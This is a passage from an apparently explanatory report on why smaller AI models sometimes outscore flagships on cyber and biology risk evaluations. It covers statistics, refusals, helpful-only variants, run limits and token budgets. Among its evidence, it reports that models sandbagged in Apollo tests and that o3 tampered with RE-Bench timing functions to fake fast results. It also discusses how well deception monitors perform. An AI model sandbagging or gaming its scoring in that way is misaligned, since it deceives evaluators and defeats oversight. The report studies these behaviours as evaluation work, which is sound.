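Here δ is the gap to detect, K is the number of runs per task for each model, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' variances between runs. ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the models' underlying success rates. The factor 7.85 corresponds to the 0.05 standard and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real.

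With Miller's example values (ω² = 1/9 and both σ² = 1/6), detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,395 tasks with one run each, about 453 with ten runs each, and about 349 even with unlimited runs. (Miller derives 1/9 from an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the models, but that correlation gives 1/12, which would lower these three task counts by 6% to 25%.) On a benchmark of 500 tasks, seven runs of each task would be enough.

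Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, arrive at a much smaller requirement. They ran six combinations of model and harness ten times each, at two settings, on 500 software problems, for 60,000 runs in all. Across the ten runs, the score of the same combination varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, at typical noise levels, two or three passes through the benchmark per model are enough to detect a 5-point gap. Their answer differs from Miller's because they hold the 500 problems fixed. Two or three passes can show which model is better on those problems, but a tester needs Miller's larger numbers to show which is better at that kind of work in general.

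Few dangerous-capability evaluations are near that size. By Miller's formula, 60 questions with ten runs each could reliably detect a gap of about 14 points, and 36 challenges a gap of about 18. Repeating a single scenario also takes many runs. Telling a 5% success rate from a 10% one requires about 430 runs of each model, and the result applies only to that scenario. Long attack simulations are expensive to repeat, and testers run few of them. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute ran a 32-step corporate attack ten times with each of two leading models. GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Anthropic's Mythos Preview three times. Fisher's test gives p = 1 for that difference, so the runs provide no basis for ranking the two.

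### Which of the recorded reversals survive

| Reversal | Evidence | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber range, unaided (GPT-5) | 2 of 30 runs against 0 of 30, p = 0.49 | Yes |
| Cyber range, with hints (GPT-5) | "Consistently" against "infrequently" on one scenario | Probably not, on that scenario |
| PaperBench (o4-mini) | 6 points across 20 papers | Possibly |
| Pattern Labs, vulnerabilities (o4-mini) | 5 points, worth fewer than two challenges | Yes |
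| Tacit knowledge, July 2026 (Terra) | Size of the lead unpublished; significance would take at least six questions, or 10 points | Very likely |
| Tacit knowledge, August 2026 (Luna) | Fewer than two questions, p = 0.5 at best | Yes |

The GPT-5 result with hints is the only one that probably reflects a real difference. OpenAI describes the two models' success on Simple Privilege Escalation in words, so testing the difference requires guessing the counts out of 30. If mini's "consistently" means 20 successes and the flagship's "infrequently" means five, p is 0.0002, which is significant even after correcting for 15 comparisons. If mini had only 15 successes to the flagship's five, p would be 0.013, just above the stricter threshold of 0.01 that applies when someone picks one scenario out of five.

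Success with hints was also rare at the time. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which OpenAI published for two open-weight models in the same month, reports that no model in its comparison solved any of the five scenarios, even with hints. Mini would therefore be unlikely to succeed so often by luck.

The evidence that mini was better at network attacks in general is much weaker. Even if it was ahead on all four scenarios it solved with hints, four wins to none gives p = 0.125. Changing that would require more scenarios, not more runs of the same five.

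## Checking whether the flagship refused, held back or cheated

A score difference too large to be chance may still come from how the models behaved. A flagship scores below its real skill if it refuses tasks, deliberately does badly on them, or cheats and gets no credit. If the smaller variant does these things less often, it can score higher even if it is worse at the tasks. Refusal is the first thing to check because it is usually obvious from the model's output.

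### How refusals lower a score

If a tester counts refusals as failures, and the refused tasks are about as hard as the rest, then

score = skill × (1 − refusal rate)

where skill is the model's success rate on the tasks it attempts. Suppose the flagship has a skill of 60% and refuses 30% of the tasks. It scores 42%. A smaller variant with a skill of 50% that refuses only 5% scores 47.5%. In this example the flagship falls behind once it refuses more than about 21% of the tasks. When the two models are closer in skill, it takes much less. If their skills are 60% and 57% and the smaller variant never refuses, a refusal rate of 5% is enough to bring the flagship level.

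The formula also gives the refusal rate needed to explain a case where the smaller model scored higher. On the Pattern Labs vulnerability challenges, o4-mini scored 34% and o3 scored 29%. If the two were equally skilled and o4-mini refused nothing, o3 would have had to refuse about 15% of its runs to produce that gap.

On tests scored by pass@k, the effect of refusals depends on whether they occur at random or always on the same tasks. A model that succeeds on 10% of the runs it attempts has a 72% chance of at least one success in 12 runs if it refuses none. If it refuses 30% of runs at random, that chance falls only to 58%. But if it refuses the same tasks every time, it scores zero on them however many runs it gets.

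A low refusal rate on one biology test doesn't mean the rate will be low on another. Gpt-5-thinking refused everything in SecureBio's agent and long-form tests, but OpenAI reports that refusals were "rare or absent" on SecureBio's static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions.

Counting only outright refusals can also miss cases where the model held back. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to give "safe completions", which are answers that are as helpful as its safety policy allows. If a question could serve either research or an attack, the model may give a general answer and leave out the details someone would need to act on it. A grader looking for those details would probably mark the answer down, but the tester would not count it as a refusal.

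Models also decline to answer when they are unsure. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, leaving about half unanswered. Its predecessor o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. A test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards guessing, so it would rank o4-mini slightly higher, even though gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it attempted and o4-mini on 24%. Gpt-5-thinking-mini may have attempted only the questions it found easiest, so 46% probably overstates what it knows.

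### Whether smaller models refuse less

The best evidence that refusals could reverse the ranking of models within a family comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. They scored the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, so a refusal could not affect the result. Separately, they measured compliance, the share of 283 openly harmful biology questions that the model answered. They multiplied accuracy by compliance to estimate how much dangerous help a model would give, and repeated the measurements after retraining each model to comply.

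| Model | With safeguards (accuracy × compliance) | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.50 | 0.67 × 0.79 = 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.75 × 0.43 = 0.32 | 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 0.84 × 0.21 = 0.18 | 0.84 × 0.92 = 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.73 × 0.00 = 0.00 | 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.83 × 0.39 = 0.32 | 0.82 × 0.81 = 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.03 | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 |

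With safeguards in place, the smallest Qwen model in the table scores nearly three times as high as the largest, and Llama 70B (70 billion parameters) scores far higher than Llama 405B. After retraining, the largest model in each family scores highest. The gap between the safeguarded and retrained versions generally widens with model size, but Llama 70B is an exception because it complied so often before retraining.

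The results show that models in a real family can differ enough in their refusals to outweigh a clear difference in knowledge. The reversals appear only in the product, which is a proxy and not an actual test. The larger models were more accurate on the multiple-choice questions throughout.

The smaller model in a family doesn't always refuse less. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that refusal improves with size, which fits Qwen, where compliance fell from 75% to 21% as size increased. It fits Llama poorly, because the 8B model refused practically every question while the 70B model answered 39% of them.

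Distillation gives a more specific reason to expect fewer refusals. A student that learns from a teacher's solutions to maths and coding problems may never get the teacher's safety training. DeepSeek's R1, for example, went through a stage of reinforcement learning that used 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. For the small models that DeepSeek distilled from it, there is no record of any such stage, according to Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*

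Distillation can greatly reduce a model's resistance to harmful prompts. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models that had not gone through this training. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the chat models resisted 80% of attacks and the distilled ones 20%. But these figures compare models before and after distillation. When a smaller or cheaper model outscores a flagship, the comparison is between a student and its teacher, or at least between two models in the same family, and that gap could be larger or smaller.

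Related training can also increase refusals. Kini and colleagues found that refusals of harmless questions about ethics rose from 0.5% to 83% after developers fine-tuned models on written-out reasoning. In tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, which was distilled from a much larger Qwen model without reinforcement learning, refused more often than the DeepSeek students did. We therefore can't predict how often a model will refuse just from knowing that it was distilled.

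Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that refusal can depend partly on chance. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and sampled up to 25 answers to each. On some prompts, the same model refused in some runs and complied in others, depending on how its reasoning went. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether it refused. One run per task is therefore too few to measure a refusal rate, just as it is too few to measure skill.

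Published safeguard scores give little reason to think that refusals explain o4-mini's lead over o3 on hacking challenges. OpenAI found that o3 wrongly refused 16% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, and o4-mini 19%. On a harder set of harmful requests, o3 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time and o4-mini 90%. If the models behaved similarly on the hacking challenges, refusals would have lowered o4-mini's score slightly more than o3's.

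Refusal is harder to rule out for the GPT-5 cyber range. The flagship succeeded in some scenarios when given hints, so it didn't refuse those outright, but it could have refused on some runs. That would fit OpenAI's remark about shorter runs, since a refusal partway through would end a run early. Only the transcripts would show whether the short runs ended in refusals.

### Why a helpful-only model is an imperfect fix

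Testing helpful-only versions of both models removes most refusals. The trouble is that the extra training can also lower skill. SecureBio ran each of these static tests ten times on the normal and helpful-only versions of two flagships, and OpenAI published the average scores:

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking, normal | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | o3, normal | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
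| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 46.0% | 40.6% | 44.8% | 40.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 46.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 41.1% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 47.3% |

The helpful-only version did worse in six of these eight comparisons. On the Human Pathogen test, it scored 10.8 points lower for gpt-5-thinking and 12.3 points lower for o3. Variation between runs can't explain drops this large, because SecureBio's ten scores for each version had a standard deviation of only 2 to 3 points. The gpt-5-thinking drop is about eight standard errors.

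The extra training is the most likely cause, but the two GPT-5 versions date from 13 July and 26 July, so they may also differ in other ways. The normal models hardly ever refused these questions, so the helpful-only versions had little room to score higher here and could score lower. The normal models refused more often on the agent tests, so the helpful-only versions had more room to improve there.

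This flaw alone can create a reversal. If the normal version of a smaller variant scored 48% on the Human Pathogen test, it would trail the normal flagship by almost six points but lead the helpful-only flagship by five. Scores from a helpful-only flagship and a normal smaller variant are therefore not directly comparable, even when a system card reports them side by side.

Comparing helpful-only versions of both models is better, but it may not be fair either. After Dombrowski and colleagues retrained their models to comply, they checked the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions. The quality rating fell from 0.80 to 0.58 for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, but only from 0.97 to 0.92 for the 405B model. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed in either model, so a tester who checked only that would have missed the damage. If helpful-only training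 generally damages small models more, it could hide a real advantage of the smaller variant.

A reasonable approach is to test both versions of both models and use each model's better score on each test. This slightly favours whichever model has noisier results, but it guards against refusals and damage from retraining.

### Whether the flagship held back

A model could also attempt a task but deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. To sandbag a risk evaluation, a model would have to recognise the test, have some reason to appear less capable, and fail in a way that looks genuine. Flagships may be better at this than smaller models, so sandbagging is a possible cause of reversals.

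Apollo Research found that o3 and the smaller o4-mini both sometimes deliberately underperformed on evaluations or sabotaged tasks when this served a goal and they could plausibly deny it. But Apollo had supplied the goal and strongly nudged the models to pursue it, so the results are weak evidence about an ordinary hacking test, in which nobody gives the model a reason to fail. Both models also scored lower on Apollo's tests of scheming than the older o1, so the behaviour did not simply grow with capability.

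METR looked for sandbagging when it tested o3 in April 2025 and noticed no sign of it in the model's outputs, but it had no access to o3's internal reasoning, where the signs would be easier to find. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR as saying it would have been more worried if OpenAI had predicted that o3 could manage much longer tasks than METR had measured, because o3 might then have been "playing dumb". METR did not think this especially likely. Its remark suggests comparing a flagship's results with the developer's forecast, which is often made before training ends. A flagship that falls far short of its forecast only on dangerous tasks deserves a closer look.

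Awareness of being tested is one part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Model size does not reliably predict situational awareness either. Google found Gemini 3.7 Flash stronger on it than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models belong to different generations, so this is not strictly a reversal, but it is a reason to check the smaller variant for sandbagging too, although a model that can recognise a test will not necessarily choose to fail it.

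Sandbagging is a weak explanation for the GPT-5 reversal. The flagship would have had to hide its skill on the cyber range while matching the smaller variant at capture-the-flag and beating it on several AI research tests in the same system card. o3's results on the Pattern Labs challenges don't look like deliberate failure either, because its success rate fell as the difficulty rose, as one would expect from a model doing its best. A skilled sandbagger could imitate that pattern, so the evidence makes sandbagging less likely but doesn't rule it out.

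### Cheating that counts as failure

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. Testers who catch it usually give no credit, which may have contributed to o4-mini outscoring o3 when METR ran both models on five AI research tasks from RE-Bench. The models' system card does not report this reversal. o3's average appears to be the lowest on METR's chart. Most of o4-mini's advantage seems to come from a single task, Optimize a Kernel, which requires making an operation on a graphics chip run faster.

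o3 also cheated on that task. OpenAI reports that METR caught it successfully tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. In some of them, it replaced the functions that measured running time, so that its code appeared to finish almost instantly. METR scored these attempts as failures. Across all of o3's RE-Bench attempts, METR identified cheating in 7 of 164, according to the passages thezvi quotes. If METR had accepted those seven scores, o3's total would have been "well beyond expert performance", so its ranking on this benchmark depended heavily on how METR treated 4% of its attempts.

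Even if o3 had worked honestly, it might not have beaten o4-mini. METR often takes the best score from a group of attempts, which reduces the effect of a few zeros. Suppose it draws groups of four from o3's 24 kernel attempts, five of which were cheats. The chance that all four are cheats is C(5, 4) / C(24, 4), or about 0.05%, and the average group contains 3.2 honest attempts. Scoring the cheats as zero is therefore roughly like giving o3 three attempts where o4-mini gets four. That would lower o3's score, but probably not enough to explain a large gap.

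Failed cheating may have lowered o3's scores even more. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) found o3 cheating or trying to cheat in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench rate was therefore 30% or more, against 4% in the April count. The two counts may not cover the same runs or the same version of o3. But METR had by then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had first found cheating, and many of the additional cases were failed attempts to cheat. Those runs score badly without any correction, because the model spent its effort on a trick that didn't work. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually tried to cheat in every run, so its score there is almost no evidence of what it could do without cheating.

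Chance is a serious alternative explanation for o3's RE-Bench result. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *why does metr score o3 as effective for such a long time* advises against reading much into that result because it rests on only five tasks. METR's time horizons come from almost 200 tasks, and o3 was ahead of o4-mini on those. Cheating also affected those results much less. METR found 8 cases in over 1,000 attempts, and ignoring them would have added about five minutes to o3's time horizon of an hour and a half. If o4-mini needed no such correction, o3's 15-minute lead would have been about 20 minutes.

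The scoring rule can decide which model ranks first. Suppose a flagship succeeds on 60% of its honest runs and cheats successfully on 20% of all runs, while a smaller variant succeeds on 50% of its runs and never cheats.

| How the tester scores cheating | Flagship | Smaller variant |
|---|---|---|
| As a success | 68% | 50% |
| As a failure | 48% | 50% |
| Leaves those runs out | 60% | 50% |

Only the middle rule, which counts cheated runs as failures, produces a reversal. It is the right rule for a customer, who has no use for a program that only looks fast. It is less suitable for judging danger, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it without cheating. In a hacking test, finding an unintended way in may itself show the skill being tested. Leaving out the cheated runs can also mislead, because a model may cheat mainly when it is stuck, and the remaining runs then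 make it look better than it is.

The cleanest solution is to close the loophole and run the test again. Telling the model not to cheat is not enough. METR tried several instructions of this kind on one task, running each 20 times, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. In another case, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time, so it had not misunderstood the task.

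### What to look for in the records

It makes sense to check the smaller variant's successes first, because there are often very few and undetected cheating may explain its higher score. There were two on the unaided cyber range. If both hold up, the next step is to read the flagship's failed runs and separate those where it refused outright, answered vaguely, gave up early, tried to cheat, or made an honest attempt and failed. A random sample is sometimes enough. If 60 randomly chosen runs contain no refusals, the true refusal rate is probably below 5% (the usual rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of runs).

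Larger tests need some automatic screening. On RE-Bench, METR picked out suspiciously high scores. On HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail, it had another model read the transcripts. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs.

METR also tried both methods on one set of runs by an older Claude model. The transcript reader found four cases of cheating and the high-score method found three, with two cases in common. A formula ecologists use to estimate animal populations from such overlaps suggests a total of about 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, or one more than the five found. The formula assumes that the methods miss cases independently, but subtle cheating would probably escape both, so six is better read as a minimum.

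Reading the model's internal reasoning helps a great deal, where testers can see it. OpenAI found that automated monitors worked much better when they had access to the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions. Its deception monitor still made mistakes, as 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive and it caught 84% of all the deceptive ones. Monitors also tend to work better when the reasoning is longer, so in a case like the GPT-5 cyber range, where the flagship's runs were shorter, a monitor might miss more of the flagship's misbehaviour than of the smaller variant's.

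Outside testers can get some of this information without seeing the reasoning. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote a classifier for reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on the hidden reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. OpenAI then shared the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 others chosen at random, which let METR confirm that the flagged reasoning was about cheating.

After counting the refusals, the tester can quickly calculate each model's score with refusals counted as failures, left out, and counted as successes. A reader can sometimes do this from published figures. Astra scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench with refusals counted as failures and 63.5% with them counted as successes, which implies that it refused 15.1% of the questions and got 57% of the rest right.

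In the example at the start of this section, the flagship scores 42%, 60% and 72% under the three rules, and the smaller variant scores 47.5%, 50% and 52.5%. The smaller variant leads only when refusals count as failures, so refusals are the likely cause. If a smaller variant leads under all three rules, refusals alone can't explain its lead. If it leads when refusals are left out but not when they count as successes, whether refusals explain the lead depends on how the flagship would have done on the tasks it refused. Those may well be the most dangerous and difficult tasks, so the tester should rerun them with a helpful-only version of the flagship.

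## Checking how long each model was able or willing to work

A model that isn't deliberately underperforming can still score below its ability if its run ends too soon. It may stop early because it concludes that it has finished or is stuck. It may also use up its tokens or time on reasoning before it has tried much. If turns are capped, a model that puts several commands into each turn gets more done than one that runs them one at a time. A smaller variant can benefit from any of these differences without being better at the task.

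For each run, the tester needs to know how many turns, tokens and minutes it took, and whether the model or a limit ended it. The logs usually show this. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests how agents search for a way through unfamiliar tools, separates the runs that reached its limit of 100 actions from those in which the agent quit.

### OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-5 reversal

OpenAI published no data to support its view that gpt-5-thinking did worse than gpt-5-thinking-mini because its runs were shorter. It did not report run lengths or say whether "shorter length" meant fewer turns, tokens or minutes, what limit applied, or how the short runs ended.

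A lower verbosity setting probably doesn't explain the short runs, since OpenAI ran these evaluations at each model's maximum trained-in verbosity. Success doesn't explain them either. A run ends when the model succeeds, so the model that succeeds more often should have shorter runs, other things being equal, but mini succeeded more often and still ran longer.

But the flagship's runs may have been short because it lacked the skill to get further. A model that finds no way into the first machine may run out of ideas and stop, while one that breaks in has a second machine to attack.

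OpenAI's training may have made the flagship more likely to give up early. To make gpt-5-thinking more honest, OpenAI gave it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for example because they were far too large or needed network access it didn't have, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. A model trained this way might also give up on a network that it could have broken into with more work. This is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't connect the training with the cyber range, and it describes the training only for the flagship.

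The Pattern Labs results loosely fit OpenAI's explanation. With a limit of 50 turns, gpt-5-thinking succeeded in 49% of attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 29% for o3 four months earlier. On OpenAI's cyber range, gpt-5-thinking did only about as well as o3. Perhaps it had become more skilled but lacked the persistence that the longer scenarios required. However, the two tests use different networks, and OpenAI reports no Pattern Labs result for mini, so the comparison can't show whether the explanation is right.

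OpenAI could learn more by checking its existing logs for how far into the run each of mini's successes came. If most came after the point at which the flagship usually stopped, persistence probably made the difference. If most came earlier, the flagship had worked long enough to succeed too, so persistence doesn't explain mini's higher score.

In a more convincing new experiment, the harness would tell either model it had budget left whenever it tried to stop, and ask it to continue or try another approach. If the flagship then caught up with mini, OpenAI's explanation would be right. If the flagship instead spent the extra turns repeating commands that had already failed, mini would seem to have some skill that the flagship lacks.

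*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used a similar method on six flagships, including GPT-5. Each model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one version of the test, the model learned only that its answer had been saved, and a prompt invited it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. The run continued until the model had used its token budget or a separate model judged that it had given equivalent answers three times in a row. The chance to resubmit improved performance on all five benchmarks, so flagships often stop before they reach the limit of their ability. This part of the study included no smaller variants, so it can't show whether smaller models stop less readily.

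If early stopping explains the GPT-5 reversal, the flagship's low score is poor evidence that it was the safer model, because an attacker can tell a model to keep going as easily as a tester can.

### How limits differ

Limits on turns differ widely. Pattern Labs capped turns at 50, and Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes an early hacking benchmark that allowed 15. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work in which the security firm Irregular allowed up to 1,000.

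Time limits vary even more. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* limits each run to 1,000 seconds, and Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* defaults to ten minutes. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI gives a model 24 hours, and up to 100 hours in some experiments.

AISI limits how many tokens a model can use, and has used a limit of 2.5 million per attempt on its narrow hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues used data from runs with limits of 50 million tokens on such tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

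The unit of a limit matters as much as its size, because a cap on turns penalises a model that takes many small steps. The same model can do that at one setting and not at another. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it took an average of 21.5 turns with reasoning switched off and 5.4 with a little reasoning. A cap of 15 turns would have cut short many of the runs without reasoning and few of those with a little reasoning.

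A cap on tokens can have the opposite effect, depending on which tokens count. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads as well as everything it writes. At each turn, the harness sends the model the whole history of the run again, so the model reads its early turns many times over. If each turn adds a tokens to the history, then after T turns

total tokens ≈ a × T² / 2

If a token budget counts the whole context again at every turn, a model that adds 2,000 tokens per turn gets about 50 turns from 2.5 million tokens and about 224 from 50 million. A budget 20 times as large therefore allows only about 4.5 times as many turns. A model that adds 1,000 tokens per turn gets about 71 and 316 turns from the same budgets, so this kind of budget favours a model that does less per turn.

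Testers can make a token budget last longer with compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues do this when the history passes 130,000 tokens. In the example with 2,000 tokens per turn, compaction would happen about every 65 turns. If the summaries are short, 50 million tokens would then last roughly 750 turns instead of 224.

Tight token limits affect long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

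A time limit can make success impossible. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about five hours (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Wiz's limit of 1,000 seconds would have ended such a run less than 6% of the way through. If a flagship's advantage lies mainly in long tasks like this one, a short limit removes that advantage and leaves the easier tasks, on which a smaller variant has a better chance of outscoring the flagship.

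### How speed changes a time limit

Under a time limit, a faster model can write more. In 25 minutes, a model that writes 72 tokens per second produces about 108,000 tokens, and one that writes 146 per second produces about 219,000. The faster model can use the extra tokens to reason more or try more attacks.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, a hacking benchmark updated in November 2026, has 100 private labs, each built around flaws in a website or web service. The models get no source code or hints, and must prove four successive stages of an attack to solve a lab. They also get a second attempt. Two models near the top were Claude Opus 5, which runs at 72 tokens per second and solved 22 labs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which runs at 146 tokens per second and solved 21.

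The time limit appears to have been around 25 minutes, since 14 of the 20 ranked models averaged between 23.6 and 25.6 minutes per lab. Opus and DeepSeek were both in that range, but DeepSeek could write about twice as much in that time.

The difference looks much larger in BB Arena's token totals, which are 4.66 billion for DeepSeek and 705 million for Opus. But at 72 tokens per second, Opus could have written only about 10 million tokens in its recorded time across the 100 labs, so nearly all of its total must be text it read, much of it the same history reread at each turn. By the formula above, DeepSeek would need only about 2.6 times as many turns to reach 6.6 times as many tokens, if both models added the same amount per turn.

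Speed alone doesn't make a model good at these labs. Claude Haiku 5.5, the fastest ranked model at 194 tokens per second, solved none. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the slowest at 26 tokens per second, solved 12, even though at that speed it could have written at most about 39,000 tokens per lab.

DeepSeek and Opus also come from different companies, so their near-tie is not evidence of how a flagship compares with its smaller variant. BB Arena includes two such pairs. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash each solved 8 labs, although the larger model proved more stages (115 versus 102). MiMo V2.6 Pro solved 12 labs and MiMo V2.6 Flash solved 6, but chance could explain that difference (p is about 0.2).

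Neither pair tests the effect of speed, because the smaller variants were not much faster. GLM-5.3 Flash was slower than GLM-5.3, at 56 tokens per second against 77, and the two MiMo models were nearly equal. Speed depends on the service that runs the model as well as on the model's size, so a tester has to measure it rather than infer it from a name like Flash.

BB Arena left another 11 configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) unranked because safety refusals stopped them in more than 10 labs. This keeps refusals from being mistaken for a lack of skill, but it could also remove a flagship from the ranking while its smaller variant stays, so readers couldn't compare the two there.

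A controlled comparison gives some support to the idea that speed can make up for lower skill. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) stored a small model's parameters at lower precision, which raised its speed on competition maths from 42 to 69 tokens per second. The compressed model, reasoning for 2,048 tokens, scored within a percentage point of the original reasoning for 1,024. At those speeds, the compressed model would take about 30 seconds and the original about 24. The evidence is thin because the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and solved few of the problems, and with only 30 problems, a percentage point is less than one problem.

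### Models that finish early, and models that keep going

Some models on BB Arena used far less time than the apparent limit. Haiku 5.5 spent an average of 2.5 minutes per lab, with no recorded refusals. GPT-6 Sol spent 5.9 minutes and solved 5 labs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol spent 10.3 minutes and solved 12. Haiku and GPT-6 Sol may have stopped trying too soon.

Haiku doesn't always finish early. On Vals AI's *CyberBench*, also from November 2026, it worked for nearly 33 minutes per test, about 13 times as long as on BB Arena. In CyberBench, models receive the source code of real programs and must either write an input that causes a crash or repair a flaw that someone else has found. How long a model works evidently depends on the task and the harness as well as the model, so run lengths on one test don't reliably predict those on another.

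CyberBench also shows why it isn't enough to find that the smaller variant used more tokens:

| Family | Flagship | Smaller variant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 5.5 | Opus (CVP): 74.58%, 6.80 million tokens per test | Haiku: 75.48%, 19.50 million |
| MiMo V2.6 | Pro: 72.86%, 3.73 million | Flash: 75.36%, 5.29 million |
| GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3: 72.08%, 9.28 million | Flash: 67.86%, 8.38 million |
| GPT-5.6 | Sol: 76.31%, 4.34 million | Luna: 73.63%, 10.21 million |

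Haiku and MiMo Flash both used more tokens than their flagships and scored higher. But Luna used more than twice as many tokens as Sol and still scored lower. The two leads are also small, about one task and three tasks out of 116, so they may not need an explanation.

Opus 5.5 appears twice in the CyberBench results. The entry without the CVP label scored lower, at 55.36%, probably because of refusals, which Vals AI counts as failures. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.07% with an average duration of just over four minutes, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol scored 77.98% with an average of 12 minutes. Astra is strong on other hacking tests, so it more likely refused many tasks than failed to find solutions. Testers should exclude refused runs before comparing run lengths.

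### Experiments that change only the budget

Comparing two models can't separate persistence from skill, because the models differ in both. Testing one model with different limits on how long it can work is more informative.

Models usually do better on hacking tasks with a larger token budget. AISI found that success rates rise by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and also found no plateau.

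As an illustration, AISI describes a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. On a test like that, a flagship that used half as many tokens as its smaller variant would lose about five points. o4-mini beat o3 by the same margin on the Pattern Labs vulnerability challenges.

A fixed token budget holds some models back more than others. Raising one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task it could reliably complete from about 40 minutes of human work to about four hours. AISI found that newer models generally gain more from extra budget than older ones. Flagships could plausibly also gain more than smaller variants, in which case a tight budget would hide more of the flagship's skill. However, AISI compared model generations, not sizes.

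A larger token budget does not always help. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest of AISI's narrow hacking tasks with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens, so more tokens could hardly have improved their results. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

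### Experiments that change only the reasoning effort

Raising the effort setting has less consistent effects than raising the budget. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared lower and higher effort for four models, including o4-mini, and higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This split would be unsurprising if effort made no consistent difference (p = 0.4).

Later models show clearer gains from higher effort on some tests. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, raising effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate by 26.3 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 13.5. Agents also took up to 3.8 times as many turns at higher effort. A tester who raises the effort setting but keeps a tight cap on turns could therefore lower a model's score.

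Sun and colleagues measured the same lengthening on software tasks. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting, its average run grew from 14.7 turns at low effort to 28.4 at the highest. Sol didn't always solve more tasks with extra effort. On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, it solved 76 at high effort and 73 at the next setting up, where it failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved five it had failed. A split like that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.58), and in a follow-up with four runs per task, such losses were about as common as chance would produce.

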